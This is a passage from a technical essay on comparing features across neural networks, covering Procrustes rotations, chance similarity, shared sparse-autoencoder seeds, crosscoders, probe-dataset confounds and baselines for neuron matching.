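2. Compute $M = B^{\top}A$. Each entry adds up the products of one dimension of B and one dimension of A over all the inputs.
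3. Find the singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has the singular values $\sigma_k$ on its diagonal.
4. Set $R = UV^{\top}$.
5. Multiply B's activations or decoder vectors, written as rows, by $R$. Then compute cosines with A's vectors as usual.

To see why this works, expand the squared distance:

$$\lVert BR - A\rVert_F^2 = \lVert B\rVert_F^2 + \lVert A\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\text{tr}(R^{\top}M).$$

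The first two terms do not depend on $R$, so the best rotation maximises the last trace. This trace equals $\sum_k \sigma_k z_{kk}$, where $Z = V^{\top}R^{\top}U$. Because $Z$ is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1. The maximum is therefore $\sum_k \sigma_k$, and $R = UV^{\top}$ reaches it by making $Z$ the identity. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

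$$s = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}.$$

For example, suppose A's activations on four inputs are (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), while B's are (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 0). The two vectors for each input are perpendicular, so the raw similarity is zero. The fit gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

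with singular values of 8 and 2. The squared entries of each activation matrix add up to 10, so $s$ = (8 + 2)/10 = 1. Multiplying B's rows by $R$ reproduces A's rows exactly.

### What different maps leave free

A rotation is one of several maps a researcher could fit. The most restrictive is a reordering, which pairs each dimension of B with one dimension of A. If a reordering fits well, individual neurons correspond.

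A rotation can mix all the dimensions, so a good fit is no longer evidence about individual neurons. The rotation can still test a dictionary of latents, because it turns all the decoder vectors together and preserves the angles between them. If two latents in B have a cosine of 0.3, they still do after the rotation. The same rotation has to fit thousands of decoder vectors, so it can't adjust one latent without moving others.

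A general linear map can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it, which changes the angles between vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but stretching the second axis tenfold makes them perpendicular. A good linear fit therefore shows that one network's activations can be predicted from the other's, but not that the two networks arrange their features in the same way.

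Every reordering is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is linear. The best fit from a broader class of maps therefore never has a larger squared error on the inputs used for the fit, regardless of how much the networks have in common.

The freer map may still suit some purposes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses affine maps, which are linear maps plus a constant shift, between models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. It uses these maps to turn a smaller model's SAE into a starting point for training one on a larger model, and reports that this reduces computation by 50%. The result supports the claim that the models share usable linear structure, but it does not measure how many latents they share.

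### How much agreement a fitted map creates

Fitting a rotation makes unrelated networks look similar too. Suppose all the entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of $M$ then adds up $n$ unrelated products, so $M$ behaves like $\sqrt{n}$ times a $d \times d$ matrix of standard normal numbers. Random-matrix theory gives the average singular value of such a matrix as $\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{d}$, or about $0.85\sqrt{d}$. There are $d$ singular values, and $\lVert A\rVert_F\lVert B\rVert_F$ is about $nd$, so

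$$s \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}\cdot d \cdot 0.85\sqrt{d}}{nd} = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With 512 dimensions and 5,000 inputs, the fitted similarity is 0.27 for networks that have nothing in common. The table compares this with the other maps. For the linear map, the similarity is the correlation between A's activations and the values predicted from B's activations. With $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, this correlation is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ by chance.

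| Map | Continuous parameters at $d$ = 512 | Chance similarity at $n$ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0 | 0.04 |
| Rotation | 130,816 | 0.27 |
| Linear map | 262,144 | 0.32 |

Canonical correlation is even more flexible because it chooses weighted combinations of dimensions in both networks. In the same example, chance alone would produce a largest canonical correlation of about 0.61. When each layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, all the canonical correlations are normally exactly 1, even for unrelated networks, just as group matching is perfect in that case.

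The remedy is to fit the map on one set of inputs and calculate the score on another set, taken from different documents. A rotation fitted to chance patterns in the first set should not match the second, so the similarity of unrelated networks averages zero there. A permutation null can serve the same purpose if the map is refitted for each permutation.

### One SAE applied to nine networks

McCann tested learned rotations on nine Pythia-70m networks trained from different seeds. McCann trained an SAE for each network, then applied the first network's SAE to the activations of the others, both before and after a Procrustes rotation.

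Without the rotation, the SAE had negative average explained variance from the output of the third block onward, so it did worse than always predicting the mean.

McCann also ran the same text through two networks, applied the first network's SAE to both, and correlated each latent's activations across the two. This comparison needs no pairing rule because both sets of activations come from the same SAE. The ranges in the table cover the positions in the network where McCann took measurements.

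| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation of a latent's activations | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The rotation clearly recovers agreement that the raw coordinates hide, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. Explained variance suggests that the SAE works almost as well on another network, while the activation correlations suggest that many of its latents respond to different inputs there. McCann attributes the remaining differences to a smaller, non-orthogonal component. Small errors in the rotated activations could also push latents across their activation thresholds, in which case the correlations would underestimate how often the latents respond to the same inputs in both networks.

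A control in the same study shows that explained variance is a poor guide to shared features. McCann also trained a small two-layer transformer on a bracket-matching task and gave its SAEs Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAEs reconstructed this noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Real activations from other seeds scored only slightly better after rotation, at 0.976 to 0.990. The noise contains no information about brackets beyond its mean and covariance, so a high score can't establish that the SAE has found the same features in both networks.

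McCann did not report this control for Pythia, where a permutation null would help. Even with shuffled inputs, the fitted rotation would tend to align the directions in which each network's activations vary most, because these directions dominate $M$. The SAE might then reconstruct much of the variance even though the inputs no longer match.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a simple proof that reconstruction does not determine the latents. Take a linear autoencoder whose decoder vectors are the columns of $W$, all perpendicular and of length 1, and rotate them among themselves with an orthogonal matrix $Q$. The new decoder is $W' = WQ$, and

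$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}.$$

Both autoencoders therefore reconstruct every input identically and get the same reconstruction score, but their latents differ. With two latents and a rotation of 45 degrees, an input that activated one latent with a strength of 1 now activates both with a magnitude of 0.71. A penalty on activations would favour the unrotated version, because its total strength is 1 instead of 1.41.

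Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in SAEs with a sparsity constraint. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

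McCann describes fitting the rotation on a single batch and mentions no held-out set, so the rotation may have been scored on the inputs used to fit it. The Pythia data contained 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens. If the fit used all of them and they were independent, the similarity expected by chance would be about 0.08. If every ten tokens carried only as much information as one independent input, it would be about 0.24. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain all of the recovery, but a held-out score would show how much it contributes.

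### The unexplained match between raw decoder vectors

McCann's other main result is hard to reconcile with the rotations. Before any rotation, the mean best-match cosine between the decoder vectors of two networks' SAEs was 0.91–0.93 on Pythia. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with cosine above 0.5, compared with 62% at the final layer.

The fitted rotations, by contrast, were about as far from the identity as random ones. Their average distance from it was 31.99, compared with $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$ for a random rotation. By the formula for the trace, features that matched perfectly after rotation would have an average raw cosine of about 0.0006. Taking the best match among 4,096 random directions, the number in the dictionary McCann used for the activation correlations, would raise the cosine to only about 0.16.

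McCann also argues that the rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones, because their eigenvalues are spread around the unit circle as random rotations' would be. But this is weak evidence of randomness. A matrix that moves each neuron's activation to the next position in the list, and the last to the first, also has evenly spread eigenvalues and a distance of exactly 32. McCann shows that the rotations are far from any simple reordering of the neurons, but this doesn't rule out a reordering along some other set of axes, which would have the same eigenvalues. To explain the puzzle about decoder vectors, the trace only needs to be close to zero.

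If the rotation correctly relates the two networks, the decoder vectors with a raw cosine of 0.92 can't generally belong to latents for the same feature. McCann says the decoder vectors align while the encoder reads from a rotated coordinate system, but this describes the measurements without explaining them. The decoder has to reproduce the activations in their own coordinates, so if a feature's direction changes, its decoder vector should change too.

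One possible explanation is that the SAEs started training with the same random decoder vectors and stayed close to them. A dictionary of 4,096 vectors in 512 dimensions can build each activation in many ways, so each encoder could learn to use nearly the same decoder vectors for a different network. The decoders would then match even though the encoders don't transfer.

A short calculation shows how close to the start they would have to stay. If two decoder vectors each have a cosine of $c$ with the same starting vector, and training moves them in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is about

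$$c^2.$$

A cosine of 0.92 would require $c$ to be about 0.96, so each vector would have moved only about 16 degrees. This is plausible because McCann used only 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate the SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose trained theirs on 8 billion.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* gives another reason to look at the starting weights. It compares SAEs trained with different seeds on a small transformer trained on arithmetic, and on three Pythia models, including Pythia-70m. Reconstruction levelled off within tens of passes through the data, while the decoder vectors still matched no better than those of two random dictionaries. On the arithmetic model, the mean best-match cosine of TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to 0.73. SAEs can therefore reconstruct well long before their decoder vectors match, so good reconstruction doesn't explain cosines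 above 0.9.

None of this shows that McCann's SAEs had the same starting seed. Neither the paper nor the post states which seeds McCann used to initialise them, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Several checks could test it:

- See whether matched latents usually have the same index number, as in two of the pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list.
- Compute the decoder cosines again after applying the fitted rotation. Real counterparts should become more similar, while matches inherited from the start should disappear. McCann reports decoder cosines only for the raw vectors.
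- Rotate one network's activations at random and train a new SAE on them from the same starting weights. The rotation changes the direction of every feature, so if the raw cosines stay near 0.92, the features are not the cause.

McCann's experiments with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its output, also suggest that raw directions don't transfer between networks. Three vectors from one Pythia network, including one for positive and negative sentiment, changed the outputs of other networks 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the original. McCann calls these effects inverted, but the measure for Pythia was KL divergence, which is never negative and so shows how much an output changed but not whether it changed in the opposite direction. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first will correct the transfer, but reports no results for rotated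 vectors.

### Shared starting weights in other studies

Google DeepMind reportedly initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope, its widely used public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose say in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that DeepMind's interpretability team told them this.

SAE Match, a 2024 method by Balagansky and colleagues, uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents in adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the SAEs sharing a seed. Some agreement would be expected even with different seeds, because adjacent layers share the residual stream and so have largely the same coordinates. The shared seed adds a second source of agreement, and cosine similarity can't separate the two. Repeating the matching with differently seeded SAEs would show how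 much each contributes, but Paulo and Belrose do not report such a test.

The shared seed matters less in Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. The two models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so their SAEs can't start with the same decoder vectors. They also paired the latents by their activations.

How much sharing starting weights inflates overlap depends on how far the decoder vectors move during training. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that SAE training often stops improving early, while the decoder vectors are still near their starting values. To test whether an SAE needs to move them further, they trained some SAEs in which, after every step, they pulled back any decoder vector whose cosine with its random starting vector had fallen below 0.8. In others, they froze the decoder or the encoder completely.

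They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens of activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs with restricted decoder movement lost only about 6% of the explained variance. Across the standard tests, the headline scores for the restricted and fully trained SAEs were close:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
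| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE can therefore pass these tests with decoder vectors that are still close to their random starting values. If two such SAEs had the same starting weights, and their decoder vectors moved to a cosine of 0.8 with those weights in unrelated directions, the two sets of vectors would have a cosine of about 0.64 with each other. Nearly every latent would pass a cut-off of 0.5, even if the SAEs came from unrelated networks. If the cosine with the starting weights were 0.84 (an angle of about 33 degrees), they would also pass a cut-off of 0.7.

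With different starting seeds, staying close to the starting weights deflates overlap instead, which may partly explain why overlap rises with training. A fair comparison therefore needs different seeds and enough training for the overlap to level off. Korznikov and colleagues' results show that the usual tests would not detect SAEs staying near their starting weights, but they do not establish that all fully trained SAEs do so.

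Copying weights between SAEs can have the same effect as sharing a seed. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* uses affine maps to initialize a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's. This saves computation, but a later comparison of the two SAEs would count some latents as shared because one SAE got them from the other.

### Training one dictionary on several networks

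Another approach avoids both the pairing rule and the rotation by training one set of latents on two networks at once. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes such models, called crosscoders, as avoiding matching by tying the dictionaries together. In a common form, the activations $x$ of network A and $y$ of network B jointly determine the latents, which then reconstruct both:

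$$f = \text{ReLU}(E_A x + E_B y + c), \qquad \hat{x} = D_A f, \qquad \hat{y} = D_B f.$$

Here $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the encoders, $D_A$ and $D_B$ the decoders, and $c$ an offset. I leave out the decoder offsets for simplicity. Each latent has one decoder vector per network, written in that network's own coordinates. If both vectors are long, the latent contributes to both reconstructions and counts as shared. If one is close to zero, the latent counts as belonging only to the other network. The measured overlap still depends on a cut-off, which now applies to the relative lengths of the two vectors.

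Joint training favours shared latents when the number of active latents is limited, because one shared latent can help to reconstruct both networks while counting only once towards the limit. Suppose A has a feature for full stops and B has one for all punctuation, both of length 1, and half of all punctuation marks are full stops. A single latent that activates on all punctuation can reconstruct B's feature perfectly. If its decoder vector for A is half as long as A's feature, it also halves the squared error that A would have without the latent. The two decoder vectors then have lengths 0.5 and 1, so the latent is likely to count as shared even though the features differ.

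Some training penalties can instead deflate the measured overlap. If the penalty grows with the length of each decoder vector, and a feature contributes only a little to B's activations, setting its vector for B to zero may lower the total loss. The latent then appears to belong to A alone.

A researcher can measure part of this effect by shuffling one network's inputs and retraining the joint dictionary. Any latents that still count as shared don't depend on a correspondence between the networks. But this control would not detect the punctuation latent, because that latent appears shared only when both networks receive the same text.

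## How the probe dataset and shared inputs create correlation

Two units in separate networks can correlate because both respond to some third thing in the text they receive. Let $z$ be a function of the current token, such as how common it is in English. Suppose unit $a$ in network A and unit $b$ in network B each have a correlation of 0.8 with $z$ but otherwise vary independently. If all three have mean 0 and variance 1, then

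$$a = 0.8z + 0.6e_a, \qquad b = 0.8z + 0.6e_b,$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are independent of $z$ and of each other. The units have only $z$ in common, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Partial correlation measures what remains after removing the linear effect of $z$ from both units:

$$\rho_{ab\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{ab} - \rho_{az}\rho_{bz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{az}^2)(1-\rho_{bz}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64}{0.36} = 0.$$

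Like the latents for full stops and punctuation, this pair would easily beat a permutation null.

### How the mix of texts changes a correlation

The correlation between two units also depends on which kinds of text the researcher puts in the probe dataset. Suppose each unit activates on half of all code tokens, independently of the other, and never on prose. On an even mixture of code and prose, each unit is active on 25% of tokens and both are active together on 12.5%. Independent units would coincide on only 6.25%, so the correlation is

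$$\frac{0.125 - 0.25^2}{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.33.$$

On code alone, the correlation between the two units is 0. If $p$ is the share of code in the dataset, the correlation is $(1-p)/(2-p)$, which approaches 0.5 as code becomes rarer. Code makes up about 12% of the text that *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses to analyse which documents activate its neurons. At that share, the two units would have a correlation of 0.47. The added prose raises the correlation only because neither unit responds to prose.

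If each unit instead activates on 90% of code tokens, the correlation on the same mixture is 0.89, above a cut-off of 0.7. On code alone it is still 0, because the units miss tokens independently of each other.

A probe dataset can also hide a match. *Neuron Populations* treats each neuron's activation as a shared feature plus interference that differs between networks. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the ratios of the feature's variance to the variance of the interference in each neuron, the correlation is

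$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s_A)(1+1/s_B)}}.$$

The feature's variance depends on how often it occurs in the probe dataset. Suppose a feature adds 1 to both neurons whenever it occurs, and the interference has a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Share of tokens with the feature | Variance ratio $s$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The neurons respond to the feature in exactly the same way in all three rows, but only the first passes a cut-off of 0.7.

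The problem is worse for SAE latents because they are exactly zero on most tokens. A latent that activates on one token in 100,000 has a 74% chance of never activating in a sample of 30,000. If it never activates, its correlation with every other latent is undefined. Counting it as unmatched deflates the measured overlap, while dropping it restricts the result to latents that the dataset activates.

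### Common causes in text

Token identity, the most obvious common cause, also affects which pairs remain after filtering. Lan and colleagues counted the emotion words that activated 24 matched latents in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. The same 13 words appeared for both models, with similar counts. They took the similar counts as a sign of similar latents, but their filter kept only pairs with a shared top token, which would produce much of this agreement by itself.

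Position in the text can also make units correlate. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post about SAEs on the smallest GPT-2 model, plots the average activation of latents at each position. The average rises and falls about twice over the text in most layers, and four times in layers 1 to 3. The pattern disappeared when the author removed or shuffled the model's position signals. Two networks with similar position signals could therefore have correlated units even if the units responded to different words. But the post reports averages over many latents, so it does not show how strongly position affects any one of them.

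Document type is the common cause in the code example, since a shared preference for one type of document is enough to produce a positive correlation between two neurons. *Neuron Populations* finds that the strongest activations of matched neurons in larger Pythia models occur on code and mathematics more often than the amount of such text would predict. Unmatched neurons can also prefer some document types, though their preferences change less with model size.

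Start-of-text and padding tokens can distort correlations because they often produce unusual activations. Suppose two units are independent except on the first of every 300 tokens, where both activations are 20 standard deviations above their usual average. That single position raises their correlation from 0 to 0.57. Padding, which fills short texts up to a fixed length, can have the same effect over many more positions.

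Removing these positions before calculating the correlations is safer than removing the latents that respond to them, because a latent can activate strongly on a start-of-text token and still represent something else elsewhere. *Neuron Populations* does this for vision models by leaving out tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. The forum post leaves out the first token in some of its activation plots for the same reason.

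### Controlling for a common cause

Partial correlation works directly for a numerical cause such as position. If the relation isn't linear, the researcher can divide the positions into ranges and treat them as categories. For categories such as token identity, the researcher can similarly subtract each unit's average activation on a token from all its activations on that token, then correlate what is left. The result measures whether two units activate more strongly on the same occurrences of "bank", for example, rather than whether both respond to the word at all.

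This control has two practical limits. A token that occurs only once has nothing left after subtracting its average, and many words occur only once in a sample of 30,000 tokens. The control also has to capture the whole cause. In the opening example, suppose the researcher doesn't have $z$ itself but an approximation that has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Each unit then has a correlation of 0.72 with the approximation, and the partial correlation is

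$$\frac{0.64 - 0.72^2}{1 - 0.72^2} = 0.25.$$

A positive partial correlation can therefore come from an imperfect control.

Another option is to compare the units within a single kind of text, as with code above. *Neuron Populations* reports a test of this kind on a neuron from Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript and had a match in OPT-6.7B, a language model from another family. The researchers used the neuron's average activation to pick out functions from a collection of code in six programming languages. They measured the result with F1, a score that combines how many of the chosen functions were JavaScript with how much of the JavaScript was found. F1 was 0.98 for the matched neuron, 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript, and 0.06 for a random choice.

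Since every function in the collection is code, a general difference between code and prose can't explain a score of 0.98. The researchers chose the neuron using other text, so the selection was not circular. But they picked it from many candidates because it activated strongly on JavaScript, so it may not be typical of matched neurons. They tested only the neuron in Pythia. Running its partner in OPT on the same collection would show whether the two still agree within code.

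Measuring correlation separately on several datasets helps to distinguish broad causes, such as document type, from narrower ones. If two units have a correlation of 0.9 on web text, on code and on scientific papers, differences between these document types can't be the cause. A low correlation is harder to interpret because the dataset may lack the inputs that activate the units. It should therefore count against a match only if at least one of the units is active often enough on that dataset to measure.

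### Deconfounding whole-layer scores

Cui and colleagues developed a related correction for whole-layer scores in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They studied RSA and CKA, which can both compare layers using a table for each layer of how similar every pair of inputs is. They found that these tables were highly correlated with the similarities between the raw inputs, especially in the layers nearest the input. Two images that look alike tend to have similar activations in almost any network, so two networks can appear similar simply because both preserve the similarities already in the data.

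Their method removes the similarities between the raw inputs from both tables:

1. Calculate the similarity between every two inputs in network A, in network B and in the raw data. Call the tables $K_A$, $K_B$ and $K_0$.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the entries of $K_A$ from those of $K_0$, and another for $K_B$.
3. Subtract the predictions, which leaves the residual tables

$$\tilde K_A = K_A - \alpha_A - \beta_A K_0, \qquad \tilde K_B = K_B - \alpha_B - \beta_B K_0.$$

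4. Calculate RSA or CKA from the residual tables.

If the score is an ordinary correlation between the entries of the two tables, the corrected score is their partial correlation with $K_0$ held fixed. For example, if each table has a correlation of 0.8 with the raw similarities and the two tables have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.17.

Cui and colleagues tested the correction on image and language datasets with several network designs. They report that corrected scores could distinguish networks that process inputs similarly from random ones, and detect small changes to a model across tasks from different domains, where existing measures failed. The first result matters most here because a random network can preserve much of the similarity between its inputs without learning anything.

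The correction removes only the part of the similarity that a straight line can predict, but that part can include agreement that the networks had to learn. If a task requires grouping images that already look alike, successful networks will have tables close to $K_0$, and the correction will remove much of what they share. The corrected score is therefore better evidence of what networks add to the input than of everything they represent.

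It also solves a different problem from the permutation null. Gröger and colleagues cite it as a remedy for shared input statistics, which their own calibration does not address, so a study could need both. To apply the same idea to individual units, a researcher would regress each unit's activations on a description of the input, such as token identity, position and document type.

### Whether a new probe dataset changes the matches

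Lan and colleagues repeated their comparison of Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m on two probe datasets, taking 40,000 tokens from each of the large text collections OpenWebText and RedPajama. The SVCCA and RSA scores were similar, with OpenWebText slightly higher in most cases. A run with 90,000 tokens also gave similar results except at layer 3, where Lan and colleagues suggest the difference may be due to matching errors. They conclude that their method does not depend strongly on the probe data.

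That conclusion applies to their scores for the geometry of the matched latents. These scores could stay the same even if many latents changed partners, because SVCCA and RSA summarise a whole set of pairs. A more direct test would count how many latents have the same partner on both datasets. Comparing two broad collections of text is also a milder test than comparing, say, prose with code.

*Neuron Populations* compares the matched pairs themselves, though only for vision models. The researchers matched neurons in OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, with neurons in DINOv2, once using real images and once using images from a generative model. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones gave about 93% as many mutual matches as the real ones. The two sets of matches had a Jaccard index (the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of about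 0.8.

If real images produced 100 pairs, generated images would therefore produce 93, and about 86 of those would be the same pairs. About 14 of the original pairs would disappear and 7 new ones would appear, but the totals would differ by only 7, so comparing totals would hide two thirds of the changes. Some of the changes may come from using a different sample of images rather than a different kind. Matching on two separate samples of real images would show how many.

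The study's tests on language models vary only the number of tokens. For Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, the researchers used between 1,000 and 100 million tokens from the Pile, a mixed collection of text. The set of matched neurons became more stable as the sample grew, and they chose 10 million tokens for the main experiments to balance stability against computation. Lan and colleagues' main comparisons used only about 30,000. However, using more tokens from the same source doesn't test whether the matches would hold on another kind of text.

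Lan and colleagues suggest that their sample may not have been varied enough for the punctuation and padding latents they removed to activate on the concepts they represent. If so, more data might pair these latents correctly, and the filter partly compensates for a small probe dataset.

### The data used to train the SAEs

A comparison of latents involves three sets of data: the text used to train the networks, the activations used to train the SAEs, and the probe dataset. Changing the probe dataset affects only the measurement, but training an SAE on different data changes its latents, so a drop in overlap may then reflect a real difference between the two dictionaries.

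*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* measures this second effect. The author trained SAEs with different settings to reconstruct the same layer's activations, then compared their decoder vectors by cosine similarity under the best-match rule, without using a probe dataset.

| What differed between the SAEs | Share of latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Training text: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
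| Training text: TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| Training text: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Training text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Training text: the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Seed only, depending on dictionary size and training text | 55–83% |

The lowest overlaps involve TinyStories, which makes sense because an SAE trained only on children's stories gains nothing from a latent for legal citations. The low overlap between the Pile and RedPajama is more surprising, since both are broad. Each setting used only one pair of seeds, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 29% and 55% is large.

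Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on different text. EleutherAI's set used 8.2 billion tokens from the Pile, and the other used 100 million tokens from RedPajama. The two sets were noticeably similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 of Pythia-70m but had almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. They also differed in the amount of training and the number of active latents, so the type of text may not be the main reason for the low similarity. In a better-controlled comparison, with 100 million tokens each from RedPajama and OpenWebText, some layers were again similar and others were not. SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds had an average same-layer SVCCA score of only 0.376, so at this amount of training, the seed could account for much of the disagreement.

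### Aligning models with different tokenizers

*Neuron Populations* aligns activations from models with different tokenizers by going back to the bytes that encode the text:

1. Record which bytes each token covers in both models.
2. Keep only the boundaries that both tokenizers share, and use them to divide the text into spans.
3. For each model, average a neuron's activations over the tokens in each span.
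4. Correlate the averages across spans.

For example, if model A splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and model B splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", the shared spans are "unbeliev" and "able", so A's activations on "un" and "believ" are averaged.

Averaging can raise or lower a correlation. Suppose a shared signal is constant within each span, and each token adds independent interference with the same variance as the signal. The token-by-token correlation is then 0.5. If every span contains two tokens from A and one from B, averaging halves the variance of the interference in A, and the correlation becomes 0.58. If every span contains two tokens from each, the correlation becomes 0.67.

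The correlation falls if a neuron responds to only one token in the span. A neuron in A that responds to "unbelievable" can't do so before the last part of the word, so its average includes earlier tokens on which it was inactive. If half the neuron's triggers are single tokens and the other half share a span with one inactive token, its averages are 1 and 0.5. If the triggers are rare, its correlation with a neuron in B that has a value of 1 in both cases is about 0.95. This loss is fairly small, but it grows when spans contain many tokens.

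Averaging can also create a match between neurons that respond to different parts of a word. Suppose A's tokenizer splits a five-letter word after the second letter and B's splits it after the third. The tokenizers share no boundary inside the word, so the whole word becomes one span. A neuron in A that activates on the beginning and a neuron in B that activates on the end then both have high averages on that span. If both neurons activate only on this word, their correlation is 1.

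The weighting changes too, since each span counts once however many tokens it contains. Words that the tokenizers split into many pieces therefore have less influence than they would if each token counted separately. A researcher could test all these effects directly by taking two models with the same tokenizer and calculating their correlations for individual tokens, then again after averaging over the spans that a different tokenizer would impose.

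Vision models that divide images into grids of different sizes need a similar step. *Neuron Populations* resamples the activations onto a common grid by interpolating between neighbouring squares, which can also smooth out differences in exactly where two neurons respond.

### Is agreement driven by the input a false positive?

One answer is that a correlation caused by the input is a false positive. The argument has three premises:

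1. Universality is a claim about what networks learn, not about the data they receive.
2. Any two systems that register a property of the input will have correlated units, even if one of them is a simple lookup table.
3. A correlation that would arise whether or not the networks had learned the same thing is not evidence that they have.

The third premise is hard to dispute. The second is convincing for token identity, which every language model receives directly, so the argument works well for units that respond to a single token. It is weaker for properties that a network has to compute. A lookup table over individual tokens could not reliably separate the river sense of "bank" from the company sense, so a match between two units that do is better evidence of learning.

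The opposite answer is that agreement driven by the input is what universality means:

1. A feature is a property of the input that a unit represents.
2. Two units that represent the same feature must therefore correlate through the input.
3. Networks could have represented many other properties, so it is informative that they represent the same one.

The first premise is true by definition, and the second follows from it as long as the feature varies in the probe dataset. A partial correlation of zero therefore doesn't prove that a match is false. In the opening example, if $z$ is the feature that both units represent, removing it should leave only unrelated noise, so the partial correlation would be zero even though the match is correct. *Neuron Populations* likewise assumes in its model that networks trained on comparable data share a set of features, and attributes the correlation between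 matched neurons to those features.

The third premise is the weak point, because it requires that a network could have lacked the shared property. Every network receives the current token, and even an untrained one responds differently to different tokens. Agreement on such a property is little evidence of what training produced, so comparisons with untrained networks are useful.

Without any control, a high correlation supports the claim that both networks have a unit that tracks some property on this kind of text. It doesn't identify the property or show that either network had to learn it. A correlation that remains after controlling for token identity supports the stronger claim that both networks use context in a similar way, if the control was good enough. Neither result shows that the networks compute the property by the same steps. Lan and colleagues make a similar distinction between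 strong universality, where networks develop the same features and circuits, and weak universality, where they learn similar principles but implement them differently, and claim only the weak form.

The control should therefore depend on which feature the researcher claims the units share. If the claim is that both networks detect code, the two units that each activate on 90% of code tokens are a true match, and controlling for document type would be a mistake. If the claim is that both detect the same construction within code, such as a loop or a function call, the units are a false match, and the control is necessary.

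## Rotated-basis and untrained-network baselines

Two networks can have correlated units before either has learned anything. Suppose a text uses 100 different tokens equally often, and each unit in two untrained networks responds only to the current token, with a random strength for each token. The correlation between two units then depends on only 100 pairs of random numbers, however long the text is, so its standard deviation is about 0.1. The highest correlation among 4,096 candidate units would be about 0.4. A permutation null over 10 million tokens would put that maximum at about 0.001, so two networks with no learned features would easily exceed it. Real text has far more than 100 different tokens, but a few common ones make up much of it, so the effective number is well below the vocabulary size.

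The permutation null misses this agreement because shuffling the inputs removes everything that depends on them. The other baselines in the table give both networks the same input at every position and remove something else.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation null | Each unit's activation values and the relations within each network | The link between the two networks' inputs | Both networks respond to the same inputs |
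| Rotated basis | The inputs and the information in each layer | The individual neurons, and often their rare, strong activations | The agreement is concentrated in single neurons |
| Trained against untrained | The inputs, the architecture and one trained network | What the other network learned | The match needs training in both networks |
| Untrained against untrained | The inputs and the architecture | What both networks learned | Training adds agreement beyond what the inputs and architecture produce |

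### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues used the rotated basis to measure how much individual neurons matter. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 networks trained from different seeds, leaving out padding, start-of-text and newline tokens. For each neuron in one network, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then multiplied the activations of each layer in those four networks by a square matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so that each resulting artificial unit mixed all the neurons in its layer, and repeated the search.

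The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference between the two searches:

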